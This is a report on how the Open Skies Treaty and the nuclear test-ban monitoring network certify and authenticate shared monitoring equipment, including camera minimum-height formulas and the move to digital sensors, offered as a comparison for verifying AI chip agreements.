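# Jointly certified monitoring equipment in the Open Skies Treaty and the nuclear test-ban monitoring network, and what it teaches about AI chip verification

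## The two treaties and the problem of trusting another state's equipment

The Treaty on Open Skies and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) are arms-control agreements negotiated in the 1990s. Members of Open Skies fly unarmed aircraft with cameras over one another's territory to observe military forces. The CTBT bans all nuclear explosions. To check the ban, its signatories are building a worldwide network of stations that record tremors, sound waves and airborne radioactivity and send the measurements to a data centre in Vienna. The two agreements have little in common as policy, but they share a practical problem. A monitoring device sits in or over one state, another state may have built it or may operate it, and either could have a reason to rig it.

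In this report, the host is the state on whose territory the monitoring takes place (the Open Skies text uses "observed Party"). The monitoring party is the state or organisation that relies on the equipment's output to judge the host.

### Two fears

The host fears that the device collects or leaks more than the agreement allows. For example, an aircraft sent to photograph barracks could also carry a receiver for military radio traffic. The monitoring party fears that someone has altered the device to hide a violation. A camera could blur its images of one airfield, or the host could replace a seismometer's output with a recording of a quiet day. A hidden function is any undeclared capability of either kind.

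The host's fear of espionage nearly prevented the Open Skies Treaty. President Eisenhower proposed mutual overflights in 1955, but the Soviet leadership refused, saying they would legalise espionage, according to Amy Woolf's *The Open Skies Treaty* (Congressional Research Service, 2000). When President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in 1989, Soviet negotiators at first wanted to close large areas to the flights. In November 1991 they offered to open the whole country if the flights over it used Soviet aircraft and sensors, so that Soviet officials could be sure nothing unauthorised was on board. The other delegations preferred to bring their own aircraft, but they accepted the offer.

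That deal mostly shifted the problem from the host to the monitoring party. A host that supplies the aircraft no longer has to worry about foreign sensors, but the monitoring party now depends on a camera that was in the host's hangar the night before. Much of the detail in both treaties is there because a remedy for one side's fear tends to make the other's worse.

Distrust also existed within the Warsaw Pact. The United States had wanted the treaty to treat NATO and the Warsaw Pact as two teams. According to the Congressional Research Service, the East European governments did not want to rely on Soviet technology to collect their data and were interested in flying over Soviet territory themselves. After the failed Moscow coup of August 1991, the negotiators dropped the two-team design and wrote a treaty among individual states.

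Verifying international agreements on artificial intelligence raises the same difficulty. Some proposals would have states limit or declare what they do with AI chips, the processors that train and run large models. To check compliance, these proposals rely on a verification module, a hardware component that records, reports or limits what a chip does. The chip's designer may be in one country and the data centre in a rival one. The host would then worry that the module leaks its models or commercial secrets, and the monitoring party would worry that the host has tampered with the module. Open Skies and the CTBT are useful comparisons because governments that distrusted one another had to agree in detail on what would make monitoring equipment acceptable, and then had to work with what they had agreed.

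### The Treaty on Open Skies

The United States, Canada and 22 European states signed the Open Skies Treaty on 24 March 1992. Members applied it provisionally for ten years, according to SWP, a German foreign-policy institute, and it entered into force on 1 January 2002. The United States withdrew in 2020 and Russia in 2021. In late 2026 the treaty remains in force among the 32 states listed in the OSCE's *Open Skies Consultative Commission*.

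The Open Skies Treaty is meant to let every member, whatever its size, gather information about military activity that concerns it. The two largest members never needed it much for that because both had reconnaissance satellites, and most observers in 2000 expected the flights to add little to what either knew about the other. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI points out that the flights give small and medium-sized European states without satellites an independent source of intelligence. Members have carried out more than 1,500 flights since 2002.

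Observation aircraft may carry four kinds of sensor: optical cameras, video cameras, infrared line scanners (which map heat) and sideways-looking synthetic aperture radar (which builds an image from radio echoes). The agreement, reproduced in NTI's *Treaty on Open Skies*, limits each sensor's ground resolution, the smallest distance at which it shows two objects on the ground as separate. Resolution may be no finer than 30 centimetres for optical and video cameras, 50 centimetres for infrared scanners and three metres for radar. For optical cameras and infrared scanners, the limit applies at a set minimum height, because a sensor picks out finer detail from lower down. Every sensor must also be commercially available to all members. Images of this quality can show that a major force is present but not its detailed composition, which is roughly what the negotiators wanted.

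Several rules address the host's fear. The aircraft may not carry equipment for collecting or recording electronic signals, except what the agreed sensors and the aircraft itself need. To prevent collection on the way to and from the observation flight, sensors must have covers or some other device that stops them working. The crew must not be able to remove or operate these from inside the aircraft. This measure is crude but good, because a host official can check it by looking.

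The observing state may bring its own aircraft, with a "flight monitor" from the host on board, or use one supplied by the host and send a "flight representative". Not every member has its own observation aircraft. Belarus, still a member, has none, as one of its diplomats told the treaty's review conference in October 2025, according to BelTA's *MFA* (2025). After a flight, both the observing state and the host have the imagery, and any other member may request a copy.

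Each state must accept flights up to a yearly quota, and it may not fly more than it accepts. The quota was 42 for the United States and for Russia and Belarus as a group, and 12 for Germany, France and several other states. Every member sits on the Open Skies Consultative Commission (OSCC), which reviews how the quotas are distributed and settles disagreements about what the treaty means. Its working groups deal with sensors and aircraft certification. The commission decides by consensus, so a single member can block a technical rule.

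### The test-ban treaty and its monitoring network

The CTBT, adopted in 1996, is still not in force in late 2026 because it lacks nine of the 44 ratifications it requires. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (The Korea Times, 2026) lists the nine states. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither; and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Support is otherwise close to universal, with 188 signatures and 179 ratifications (Gungor, *UN chief says nuclear tests 'shatter trust,' wants global test ban*, 2026).

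Monitoring has begun even though the treaty is not in force. Until it is, the Provisional Technical Secretariat (PTS) in Vienna builds and runs the verification system. The system's core is the International Monitoring System (IMS), which will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories for radioactive samples when complete. *Putting the CTBT into practice* (Coxhead and Jepsen, 2009), a briefing for the verification research group VERTIC, lists 170 seismic stations (50 primary and 120 auxiliary), 60 for infrasound, which is sound too low to hear, 11 for sound in the oceans, and 80 for radioactive particles and gases in the air. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation, said the network was more than 90% complete in Chernenko's 2026 interview for Kommersant, *"It troubles me when states contemplate a return to nuclear testing"*. He said it can detect an explosion equivalent to 500 tonnes of TNT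 anywhere on Earth, which is about a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb and half the size its designers aimed for. He added that the detection threshold will never reach zero, so very small tests require other methods, such as on-site inspections, which cannot take place until the treaty enters into force.

In the test-ban network, the host state owns and operates the station, so a state that wanted to hide a test might itself run the seismometer nearest to the explosion. Russia, for example, hosts 32 of the 337 facilities, operates its own stations and passes the data to Vienna. The network as a whole comes under the authority of the Secretariat, and the treaty's organisation meets most of the costs, including the cost of authenticating the data, according to FAS's *Article IV*, an American article-by-article commentary. For auxiliary seismic stations, which send data only on request, the organisation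 pays for less, but it still pays for authentication.

The International Data Centre, part of the Secretariat, collects all the monitoring data and gives every member equal access to it, both raw and processed. The Secretariat has no power under the treaty to state conclusions about a country's compliance, so each government has to reach its own, usually through a national data centre that does its own analysis of the International Data Centre's results or the raw recordings. When Coxhead and Jepsen wrote, there were about 100 events a day to sort through, most of them natural. In the terms used here, the CTBT has many monitoring parties and one collector working for all of them. The treaty text (CTBTO 2023) forbids the collector's staff to take instructions from any government.

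Under this arrangement the monitoring party has more to fear than the host, which controls access to the building and knows what is in it. The host still takes some risk, because the instrument records any nearby ground vibration and every other member can obtain the recording. The treaty therefore lets states protect sensitive installations and confidential information unrelated to nuclear testing.

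### Certification and two kinds of authentication

Certification is a formal decision by a treaty's members or its organisation that equipment meets the treaty's requirements. In Open Skies, the members jointly examine an aircraft and its sensors. Under the *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty*, the monitoring network must meet the technical requirements in operational manuals. The PTS certifies each station.

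Data authentication is cryptographic evidence that data came from a given device and that nobody altered them afterwards. Equipment authentication is the monitoring party's assurance that the device is genuine and does what its owner declares. The first does not guarantee the second, though the two are easy to confuse. For example, if a host moved a certified seismometer, without altering it, onto a surface that barely transmits vibration, the signatures on its data would still be valid even though the data would be worthless.

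Writers on arms control use "authentication" and "certification" inconsistently. In the test-ban literature, "authentication" on its own usually refers to signatures on data. Specialists in nuclear warhead measurement tend to use it for equipment authentication, and many of them use "certification" for the host's own check that a foreign instrument is safe and will not reveal secrets. That sense is too narrow for Open Skies, where both sides rely on certification. This report uses the definitions above throughout, even when discussing work that uses the terms differently.

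### Four routes to trust

The most obvious way to trust a device is to inspect it. According to RTV Slon's *Od 7. do 11. septembra promatrački let iznad BiH* (2026), Bosnia and Herzegovina's defence ministry announced that a Romanian Antonov An-30 would photograph the country under Open Skies in September 2026, and that specialists from the Bosnian armed forces would examine the certified sensors before take-off. Inspection can address either fear, because it may reveal an extra receiver or a sabotaged lens. Its value depends on how much an inspector can see, and a trained inspector can assess a lens or shutter far more easily than software.

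Another approach is to test the device's output without examining its inside. This works for the Open Skies limits because they specify results. The parties can photograph a test target from a known height and measure the smallest gap visible in the image, without understanding how the camera works. The host can then confirm that the camera is no sharper than the treaty allows, and the monitoring party can confirm that it is no worse than declared. The test cannot rule out a function that stays switched off until the test is over.

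Signing the data addresses a narrower worry, that someone will change a measurement between the instrument and the people who read it. CTBT stations sign the data at the source, so a host that runs both the station and the first stretch of the communications line cannot edit the record undetected on its way to Vienna. This helps the monitoring party a good deal, though how much depends on how well the signing key and the sensor itself are protected. It does almost nothing for a host that worries about what the device collects.

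The last route is to compare the device's data with independent sources, which may be the strongest of the four for the test ban. Several stations, usually in different countries, would detect most events that matter, so a record falsified by one host would conflict with its neighbours' records. Coxhead and Jepsen count this overlap as a second assurance against tampering, in addition to the signatures. Governments can also use national seismic networks and satellites. During the negotiations some delegations objected to these national sources, because the states with the best satellites would have the most evidence to offer and might use it selectively. The United States insisted on allowing them, and the final text lets a state cite nationally gathered evidence when it requests an on-site inspection.

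Comparison needs a second source, however. A nuclear explosion provides many, because seismometers in other countries can record its tremors. A barracks photographed on an Open Skies flight produces no such signal, though a government with satellites can check the photograph against its own images. Governments without satellites, which benefit most from the flights, have much less to check it against, so they depend more heavily on what their inspectors and tests could establish before takeoff.

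## How Open Skies aircraft and cameras are certified

In November 1991, after nearly two years of argument about equipment, the Soviet Union offered to open the whole country if foreign observers flew in Soviet aircraft. *The Treaty on Open Skies* (Clear and Block, 1999), a short history from the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, traces that argument through four rounds of talks. In Ottawa in February 1990, all sides agreed to ban sensors that could monitor communications from the aircraft, but they agreed on little else about the equipment. NATO governments wanted cameras sharp enough to be militarily useful, while the Soviet delegation wanted cheaper, less capable ones. The Soviet delegation also wanted all members to share the results, because it expected Western states to use their better technology to gather intelligence over Warsaw Pact territory.

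By the Budapest round that April and May, the dispute over cameras had become one about resolution limits. The Soviet and East European delegations would accept ground resolution no finer than 30 centimetres, while NATO insisted on 15 centimetres or finer. The Soviet side agreed to allow radar, but only with strictly limited resolution. The United States continued to oppose sharing the images. John Hawes, one of its delegates, said that sharing them would encourage states to improve their camouflage.

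Ownership of the aircraft was at least as contentious. In June 1990, NATO tried to add aerial inspection to a parallel treaty on conventional forces in Europe, according to *Open Skies* (Dunay, Krasznai and colleagues, 2004), a book from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research. NATO's draft omitted the two issues most likely to cause trouble, who would own the aircraft and which sensors would be permitted, and so did the Warsaw Pact's counter-draft in August. The attempt failed, which made Open Skies more valuable, because the Soviet army had moved some 57,000 tanks, guns and armoured vehicles beyond the area covered by the conventional forces treaty, and most of that treaty's members had no satellites to track them.

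Over the next year NATO softened its position on ownership, sensor performance and the sharing of raw data, and Soviet negotiators became more flexible after the failed coup of August 1991. The last large obstacle was the "taxi option", the Soviet proposal that a host country could insist on supplying the aircraft. The United States accepted it in part in November 1991 and in full at the final round in January 1992. Clear and Block record no proposal for a jointly owned fleet, which would have been another way to divide control.

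Under the final text, which NTI reproduces, the observing state brings its own aircraft or borrows another member's, unless the host announces that it will supply one. Every member has the right to help certify the aircraft beforehand, whoever supplies it. The treaty is close to what Moscow wanted in 1990 on resolution, sharing and the taxi option, in which the host supplies the aircraft. In return for accepting lower image quality and giving up some control over the equipment, the NATO states gained the right to fly over any point in Russia, including the Far East, and to bring their own aircraft if Russia did not object.

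### What the aircraft may carry

Article IV limits the number of sensors as well as their resolution. An aircraft may use one panoramic camera, one camera pointing straight down and two pointing obliquely, one on each side. These cameras may cover the ground up to 50 kilometres either side of the flight path. The aircraft may also use one infrared scanner and one radar. The radar may cover a strip up to 25 kilometres wide on the left or right, but not both at once.

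Every sensor must be commercially available to all members, so a suspicious government can in principle buy the same model and study it at home for as long as it likes. The rule also excludes devices whose capabilities other states could only guess at.

The host and the observing state together inspect the covers or other devices that disable the sensors in transit, when the aircraft arrives and again before it leaves. Any member state where the aircraft lands on the way also inspects them.

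A limit on sharpness protects the host. But a host that supplies the aircraft could meet that limit with a very bad camera, so the treaty adds minimum standards for that case. The host must provide all four kinds of sensor at the maximum permitted capability, with a small allowance for radar, unless the two states agree otherwise. The Open Skies Consultative Commission (OSCC) set the figures for cameras in its Decision Four of June 1992. Tractatenblad's *Verdrag inzake het open luchtruim* (2002), in the Dutch government's treaty series, prints the English text. The panoramic camera must be able to achieve a resolution of 30 centimetres from a height of at least 8,000 metres, with a field of view of at least 93 degrees. A set of three other cameras must achieve the same resolution from a height between 1,000 and 2,600 metres.

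Hosts had until the start of 2006 to comply. Before then, a host needed only one panoramic camera or two ordinary ones, and neither side could use infrared scanners without the other's consent.

### From notice to report

Annex D of the treaty sets out the certification procedure. A state with a new type of aircraft gives the other members at least 60 days' notice of a seven-day certification event on its territory. They have ten days to say whether they will attend. Unless the members agree otherwise, no more than 40 visiting experts take part, with at most four from any one state.

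At least two weeks beforehand, the owner sends the participants operating instructions, photographs, and a description of every component for each sensor. The sensor must fill at least 80 per cent of the photograph's frame in one direction, presumably so that it can be seen clearly.

The ground examination lasts up to three eight-hour periods. Before it starts, the owner gives the experts the lens's measured performance, the specifications of the film and its processing, and flight-test data showing ground resolution at different heights. The experts then check that the sensors match the declaration, trace how the parts connect, and watch a demonstration. The owner must give them access to the entire aircraft and open compartments or panels as far as needed to examine the sensors. The experts may take measurements, and the owner has no right to review their notes. They may not damage or alter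 anything, so they cannot take a circuit board apart to see what is in it.

The rules also protect the owner from the visiting experts. The experts may bring video cameras, audio recorders and hand-held computers, but anything else requires the owner's approval. Both sides inventory every item before it goes on board, and the owner checks afterwards that everything has come off, because a forgotten tool could endanger the aircraft and an unfamiliar box could be a listening device.

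The next step is a test flight in clear daylight over calibration targets that the owner has laid out. For optical cameras, a target consists of groups of black and white bars of different widths, with a contrast of at least 5 to 1. Visiting experts may go to the target and check its dimensions, and the owner must lend them the equipment to do so. Other experts ride in the aircraft and watch the operators. Experts also have the right to follow the film from when the cassette is unsealed until the film is developed.

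All the participating states then analyse the results together and write a certification report. The report gives each camera's minimum height (Hmin), the lowest height at which the camera may operate without exceeding the treaty's resolution limit. The aircraft and its sensors count as certified once the participants agree on the report's contents, and nobody may use the aircraft for observation until then. Any participant can therefore block certification by withholding agreement, as the United States did in 2018 with a Russian aircraft that carried digital cameras.

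States that do not attend receive the report but have no right to reject its conclusions. The treaty gives no reason for this rule, but without it a government could skip the event and object when it was politically convenient, perhaps years later, without ever having looked at the camera. A state that wants a veto has to send experts, and they have to raise any objection alongside others who have examined the same film. If no state sends anyone, the owner carries out the test flight alone and writes the report.

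### How low a camera may fly

Because each camera has its own minimum height, the treaty can permit cameras of very different quality. OSCC Decision Three, adopted on 29 June 1992, contains the formula:

Hmin = the mean, over at least five passes, of H × (30 / L) × (0.4 / K)^0.45

- H is the aircraft's height above the ground, in metres, when it photographs the target.
- L is the ground resolution on that pass, in centimetres. It equals the width of one bar in the smallest group whose bars an analyst can still tell apart on the original negative.
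- 30 is the treaty's limit in centimetres.
- K is the target's effective modulation, a measure of contrast. It equals (C − 1) / (C + 1), where C is the ratio of the light that the film receives from the white bars to the light it receives from the black bars.
- 0.4 is the agreed modulation for judging resolution, equivalent to a contrast of about 2.3 to 1.
- 0.45 is an agreed exponent for the effect of contrast on resolution.

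Suppose an aircraft passes over the target at 2,000 metres and the smallest distinguishable bars are 40 centimetres wide. If the contrast on the film is 5 to 1, K is 4/6, or 0.667. The pass then gives 2,000 × 0.75 × 0.795, or about 1,190 metres.

The factor 30/L accounts for distance. A lens that can distinguish 40-centimetre bars at a height of 2,000 metres should distinguish 30-centimetre bars at three-quarters of that height, or 1,500 metres.

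The factor with K accounts for contrast, because black and white bars are easier to separate than a green vehicle and the field it stands in. For objects with less contrast, the aircraft has to fly as low as about 1,190 metres for the same camera to show 30 centimetres, so the correction helps the observing state here. At that height the camera could still separate the high-contrast bars at about 24 centimetres. The treaty's 30-centimetre limit therefore applies to a standard object, and a bright object on a dark background may show finer detail.

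The choice of that standard object affected the minimum height considerably. The treaty had left the OSCC to pick a contrast between 1.6 to 1 and 4 to 1 by the end of June 1992, and the commission settled on 2.3 to 1 a day before the deadline. With the same exponent, the two extremes would have given the camera in the example minimum heights of about 930 and 1,430 metres.

Technicians also have to measure the contrast between the bars from the film, because haze reduces it before the light reaches the lens. Before the flight, they expose a test strip with 21 known levels of light onto the film. They measure how dark each step becomes to get a curve relating darkness to light, then use it to calculate how much light came from each kind of bar.

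Suppose haze cuts the contrast from 5:1 to 3:1. If the film follows the agreed exponent exactly, the smallest distinguishable bars grow from 40 to about 45.5 centimetres. Without the contrast factor, the minimum height would fall from 1,500 metres on the clear day to 1,320 on the hazy one, and a state could gain permission to fly lower by testing in poor weather. With the factor, the minimum height is 1,190 metres on both days.

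Analysts judge by eye which bars they can separate, and the bars vary in size by steps, so any single pass gives a rather coarse result. Averaging at least five passes reduces the effect of vibration and of small errors in reading the film.

A state that plans to fly over others is tempted to make its camera perform badly in the test, because that lowers the minimum height at which it may fly. If poor focus or careless development made the smallest visible bars 60 centimetres wide instead of 40, the minimum height in the example would be about 795 metres. At that height the camera, working properly, would achieve 20 centimetres against the standard contrast, much finer than the limit allows. A host that supplies its own aircraft is tempted instead to certify a good camera and deliver worse pictures on the actual flight. This is why the visitors may watch the film's development, and why the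 certified height applies to one combination of lens, filter and film.

The minimum height is easy to enforce during an observation flight. The flight plan must respect it, and equipment or crew record the aircraft's height for the film's annotations. The host may put two flight monitors on a visiting aircraft, plus one for each sensor control station, though small aircraft on short flights need to carry only two monitors in total. The monitors can move around the cabin, including the flight deck, and watch both the flight and the sensors. If an unplanned deviation takes the aircraft below a sensor's minimum height, the host may forbid the use of that sensor.

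A radar's resolution does not depend on height, so flying higher cannot correct a radar that is too sharp. Under Decision Seven, of December 1992, analysts therefore measure resolution directly, using nine metal corner reflectors set out in a square 100 to 120 metres apart. They measure how wide each reflector's echo appears in the image and average the results. For two secondary measures, which concern false echoes, the method uses manufacturer's information that the owner provides, so the visitors depend on the owner's honesty.

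The OSCC added methods for video cameras and infrared scanners in October 1994.

### Type certification and its gap

With type certification, a state needs to present only one example of an aircraft with a given set of sensors, and approval of that example covers every unit of the same type and configuration. Repeating the whole event for every aircraft would have been expensive, particularly for the smaller members. Under OSCC Decision One, the owner pays for the certification and one valid test flight, while visitors cover their own travel.

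The drawback is that experts never certify the second aircraft, which might have a different lens or extra wiring. If the owner changes a sensor, it must give 90 days' notice and have the new one certified before use. To catch undisclosed changes, the treaty relies mainly on an inspection before each flight.

A state that has flown with an aircraft and doubts its sensors can notify all the treaty's members. The owner must then make sure that the equipment matches what the experts certified, and repair or replace it if necessary. If asked, the owner must also prove the match in a demonstration flight the next time anyone uses the aircraft. If doubts remain, the matter can go to the Open Skies Consultative Commission (OSCC). This is a weak last resort because the commission decides by consensus, so the owner, as a member, can block a decision.

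### The inspection before each flight

The rules for pre-flight inspection, in Annex F, depend on whose aircraft it is.

| | Host inspects a visiting aircraft | Observing state inspects the host's aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | Up to 10 | Up to 5 |
| Time | Up to 8 hours | Up to 8 hours |
| Scope | Sensors and the whole aircraft, including a search for forbidden equipment | Sensors and associated equipment |
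| Special tools | X-ray, ultrasound, borescope, logic analyser and others | None listed; basic recording equipment, and other items if the host approves |
| If the aircraft does not match | May forbid the flight | May accept other sensors, fly anyway, wait for a repair or cancel |

The tools in the left-hand column help find what an owner has hidden. A borescope is a thin probe with a camera for looking into cavities. X-ray and ultrasonic equipment can show objects behind panels without anyone cutting them open, and a logic analyser displays the digital signals in a circuit. The list also includes passive infrared sensors and a 35-millimetre camera. The treaty allowed the OSCC to add tools by the end of June 1992, and its Decision Two added a volt-ohm meter, which measures voltage and resistance.

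If the inspectors report a mismatch or a forbidden item, the observing state must show that the aircraft conforms. If it cannot, the host may prohibit the flight without having to prove espionage, but it must state the facts immediately and send all members a written explanation within seven days. The prohibited flight does not count against either side's quota.

An observing state that has to use the host's aircraft gets a weaker inspection. Its team of five uses basic recording equipment to inspect sensors that only the host has held since certification. This is partly reasonable, since the team doesn't need to search the host's own aircraft for devices that spy on the host, but it leaves them with fewer ways to find a camera that someone has secretly degraded.

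The demonstration flight makes up for part of this. Which side can request one after the inspection depends on who brought the aircraft. The flight lasts no more than two hours and passes over a calibration target near the airfield. The host then develops the film at the airfield in the other side's presence. If the host finds a visiting camera too sharp, it may propose a different minimum height or forbid the observation flight. If the observing state finds the host's camera too poor, it may accept substitute sensors or a delay, propose another height, or cancel the observation flight. To discourage frivolous requests, Decision One makes the requesting side pay for the demonstration's fuel and film, unless the result leads to cancellation.

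On a host's aircraft, the observing state's representatives may direct the sensors during the observation flight, or operate the sensors themselves if they gave notice beforehand. If they operate the sensors, the host is not responsible for poor results caused by how they do it.

An eight-hour inspection with this equipment has a good chance of finding an extra camera, an undeclared antenna with its cabling, or a lens that differs from the certified one. The demonstration flight should show whether a camera is much sharper or blurrier than its certificate states, but the result applies to the main flight only if nobody changes the camera in between.

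Electronics are harder to inspect. The ban on equipment for collecting electronic signals has to exempt whatever the aircraft needs to fly, so every observation aircraft carries radios and navigation receivers. Inspectors would have to establish that this equipment has no second purpose. A logic analyser will not reveal a function that stays idle during the inspection. The procedure does not require the owner to explain every program running on the aircraft's computers, and eight hours would be too short to check such an explanation.

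### Film and copies

Under the original treaty, optical cameras recorded on black-and-white film, and much of the treaty's text is about preventing anyone from switching, spoiling or secretly copying that film. The crew may not transmit data from the aircraft during the flight. After each roll is removed from the camera, it is sealed in a container with both sides present.

The film then has to be developed, and Decision Five lets the observing state choose whether to use its own laboratory or the host's. If the host arranges the processing, the film must be developed within three days of the aircraft's arrival at the point of exit. If the observing state does so, it has ten days from the aircraft's departure. The other side may send two officials to watch every step, with their own thermometers, stopwatches, litmus paper and instruments for measuring the density of the film. Before the real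 film goes in, a developed 21-step test strip must match the declared specifications. This catches bad chemicals or the wrong temperature before they can ruin the images.

If the aircraft produced a single negative, the observing state keeps it and the host may have a first-generation duplicate immediately. If duplicate cameras produced two originals, the side that did not supply the aircraft chooses one and the supplier keeps the other. A supplier that wanted to doctor one film could not know which one the other side would choose.

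Other members may request duplicates of the photographs, and Decision One requires the price to be "fair and reasonable". Two governments that have never inspected the aircraft can therefore study the same photograph. A copy cannot show that the original camera was sound, but once the host and third states have copies, publishing an altered version is risky for the observing state.

These precautions leave one gap that a host supplying the aircraft could exploit. If the observing state takes the film home to develop and the pictures are poor, the cause might be the camera, its operation, or the processing. Under Decision Five, if the two sides cannot agree on the cause, the observing state takes responsibility and the flight counts against the quotas. A host that slightly degraded its camera and kept the cause in doubt would therefore face no penalty under this rule.

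### Trial flights and the first certifications

Members practised in the years before the treaty entered into force. Dunay and colleagues count nearly 400 test flights in that period, with aircraft from 18 states. Germany's first observation aircraft was the former East German presidential Tupolev. In April 1997 a Ukrainian Antonov An-30 visited the US state of Georgia. According to Clear and Block, it was the first military aircraft from the former Warsaw Pact to fly over the United States. That August a Russian An-30 photographed the naval station at Mayport, Florida, on a joint flight.

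The flights tested most of the sensor types that the treaty allows, under conditions close to its rules. Meanwhile, the OSCC filled in procedures that the treaty had left open. Members also rehearsed certification, including at Fürstenfeldbruck in Bavaria in August 2001. After the treaty entered into force, the aircraft and sensors of 16 states passed certification, and regular observation flights began on 1 August 2002.

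The trial flights are good evidence that former adversaries could carry out the procedure together and agree on what a film showed. They are much weaker evidence that inspectors would have caught a determined cheat, because nobody has much reason to cheat on a trial flight. The optical cameras of those years were also unusually easy to check, because their performance depended mostly on glass, film, chemistry and height, all of which a visiting expert could measure.

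## The change from film to digital cameras and the 2018 dispute over a Russian aircraft

Film was becoming scarce when the members of Open Skies began work on digital cameras. *Transition to the Digital Future* (Simmons, 2010), a talk by the American chairman of the sensor working group in the Open Skies Consultative Commission (OSCC), reports that by June 2010 Kodak had announced that it was discontinuing two of the three films it made for the treaty. Some of the cameras dated from the 1970s, and nobody seriously proposed keeping them.

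The change to digital cameras was difficult because the whole inspection system relied on a property of film. Orych (2015) explains in *Entering the digital era of the Open Skies Treaty* that once a technician has developed a negative, nobody can make it resolve more detail. A digital camera records numbers that a program turns into a picture, and another program, run months later in a different country, may turn the same numbers into a sharper one. Software could also blur a single airfield or leave out a few frames. Digital files can be copied in seconds, without the laboratory that film requires and without changing the original. Experts therefore also had to consider the processing software and every disk on the aircraft.

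### The digital rules

Members revived the sensor working group in February 2005, after it had not functioned for more than seven years, according to the OSCE's *Report to the 2010 Review Conference* (2010). The treaty already permitted video cameras, and the OSCC may update an existing sensor category without sending an amendment back to national parliaments, so digital cameras were admitted as video cameras.

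In 2005 the commission revised Decision 17, on recording media, to allow DVDs and hard drives, and adopted a common file format, the Open Skies Digital Data Exchange Format (OSDDEF). A later Certification Decision set out how members share and review sensor data before a certification event and how they resolve disputes during one. In 2008 the group questioned seven camera manufacturers about their products, and the United States flew several digital cameras over the resolution target at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base and gave the images to every member. The main rules followed in May and early June 2010. Revision One to Decision 14 specified which digital cameras a state could use, and a Digital Image Processing Decision covered the software that turns their data into finished images.

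The group rejected some very good commercial cameras because it could not control them. Line scanners, a common design, sweep a row of detectors over the ground as the aircraft moves. Some models have two rows, offset by half a pixel, and software combines their output into an image with almost twice the resolution. Orych writes that the experts found no physical, verifiable way to disable this feature in the models they studied, so they excluded those models. They later excluded all optical line scanners because even the ordinary ones need elaborate processing to produce an undistorted picture.

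That left framing cameras, which capture a whole rectangle at once. The width of ground that one pixel covers is simple geometry:

ground width of a pixel = height × width of the pixel / focal length of the lens

The cameras on Germany's new aircraft have pixels 4.6 micrometres wide and lenses from 23 to 90 millimetres. Each pixel covers about 31 centimetres of ground with the shortest lens at an altitude of 1,550 metres, and about 30 centimetres with the longest at 5,870 metres. Hartwig Spitzer, a Hamburg physicist who sat in on the sensor group's meetings as an observer, writes in *Cooperative transparency* (2019) that a pixel of this size corresponds roughly to 30 centimetres on film as the OSCC measures it.

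The formula cannot replace a test, because the lens and the software also affect the result. Analysts still read the bar targets by eye to set each minimum height, but they now do it on a screen, so the monitor's type and resolution, the graphics card and the viewing program could influence the height they set. Polish experts studied these effects with almost 110 observers, who produced more than 2,000 minimum-height results, and the OSCC wrote the findings into its decisions.

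In the same experiment, the Polish team studied cameras with several lenses, whose software stitches small images into a large one. They found no difference in resolution between the areas where images overlapped and the rest of the picture. Many cameras put a red, green or blue filter over each pixel, and software estimates the two missing colours. American experts found that the choice of estimation method had little effect on resolution.

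The rules also require each colour band to be at least four times as wide as the distance between its centre and an agreed wavelength. For example, a green band centred 0.01 micrometres from the agreed wavelength must be at least 0.04 micrometres wide. This presumably prevents a state from fitting a narrow filter tuned to one material.

### Raw data and software

The host has the most reason to worry about the raw data, which is what the camera records before the software processes it. The digital rules bar both sides from keeping this data. The only files kept after a mission are in the OSDDEF format, which holds the processed images and the flight details the treaty requires.

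At the end of a flight, officials seal the storage devices for the journey to the processing station. With inspectors from both sides present, operators convert the raw data into finished images, duplicate them and check the duplicates. They then erase the raw data and check the erasure. The state that owns the system must document the software for all members.

*Using the Open Skies Multi Sensor System for Military Observation Missions* (Ciobanu, Kemper and colleagues, 2022) describes how Romania does this. Its operators take the removable disks from the aircraft to a set of workstations and run a converter that Intergraph Romania wrote with the camera maker's software tools. They use off-the-shelf programs to make the duplicates and wipe the disks. The wipe removes the images, the mission software and the operating system, and the operators restore the software and operating system from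 a stored copy before the next flight. Wiping everything is sensible because it removes many places where a stray copy of the images might remain, but it also makes the stored copy of the software worth checking.

Spitzer thinks that these checks prevent cheating. He cites a satellite company's representative who told him that no commercial satellite imagery has comparable authenticity, since one company handles the data alone, by methods it does not disclose. The comparison is fair, but the checks have a limit. Finding one disk empty does not rule out a second one that received the same data during the flight, so inspectors have to search the aircraft for one, much as they would for a hidden radio receiver. Documentation has a similar weakness, because it describes what the program should do, and somebody still has to establish that the program on the aircraft is the one described.

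### The An-30B and the Tu-154M

Russia was the first member to present a digital camera. Its OSDCAM 4060, made by a small Moscow company, combined consumer chips and lenses into a system of 40 small cameras. Six worked at an altitude of about 1,100 metres, 18 at around 3,400 and ten at around 6,600. The remaining six were presumably the near-infrared set, which Russia flew at about 1,400 metres.

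In a camera like this, a lens that shows 30 centimetres from 6,600 metres could, by simple proportion, show about five centimetres from 1,100 metres, so the host needs to know which lenses are working at each height. Orych mentions metal covers for the sets of lenses not in use.

Fifty-eight experts from 22 states took part in the certification event in Russia from 21 to 27 September 2013. They flew demonstration flights, inspected the aircraft and sensors, watched the creation of the OSDDEF files and determined a minimum height for each configuration. Orych calls the event "slightly problematic" but successful in the end.

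The United States then withheld its signature for eight months. On 2 June 2014 TASS's *US certifies Russia's new surveillance equipment for Open Skies flights* quoted a State Department source saying that Washington had approved the sensor for the Antonov An-30B, and reported that the Pentagon had opposed it. Spitzer attributes the delay to some American agencies' suspicion of what the camera could collect, and says they lost to officials who argued that a 30-centimetre resolution is the same whether the image comes from film or a digital sensor. The first digital observation flight, over Poland, followed in July.

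By then certification took much longer than the seven-day event in the original treaty. Spitzer lists five steps: the owner's flight tests, a package of technical documents, a pre-certification demonstration, a meeting to settle remaining questions, and the certification event itself. Russia went through them again for the Tupolev Tu-154M, a longer-range jet. Defense News' *Pentagon Official Decries Russian Flights Over US* (2016) reported that Russia submitted the technical data on 22 February 2016. The submission started a 120-day review.

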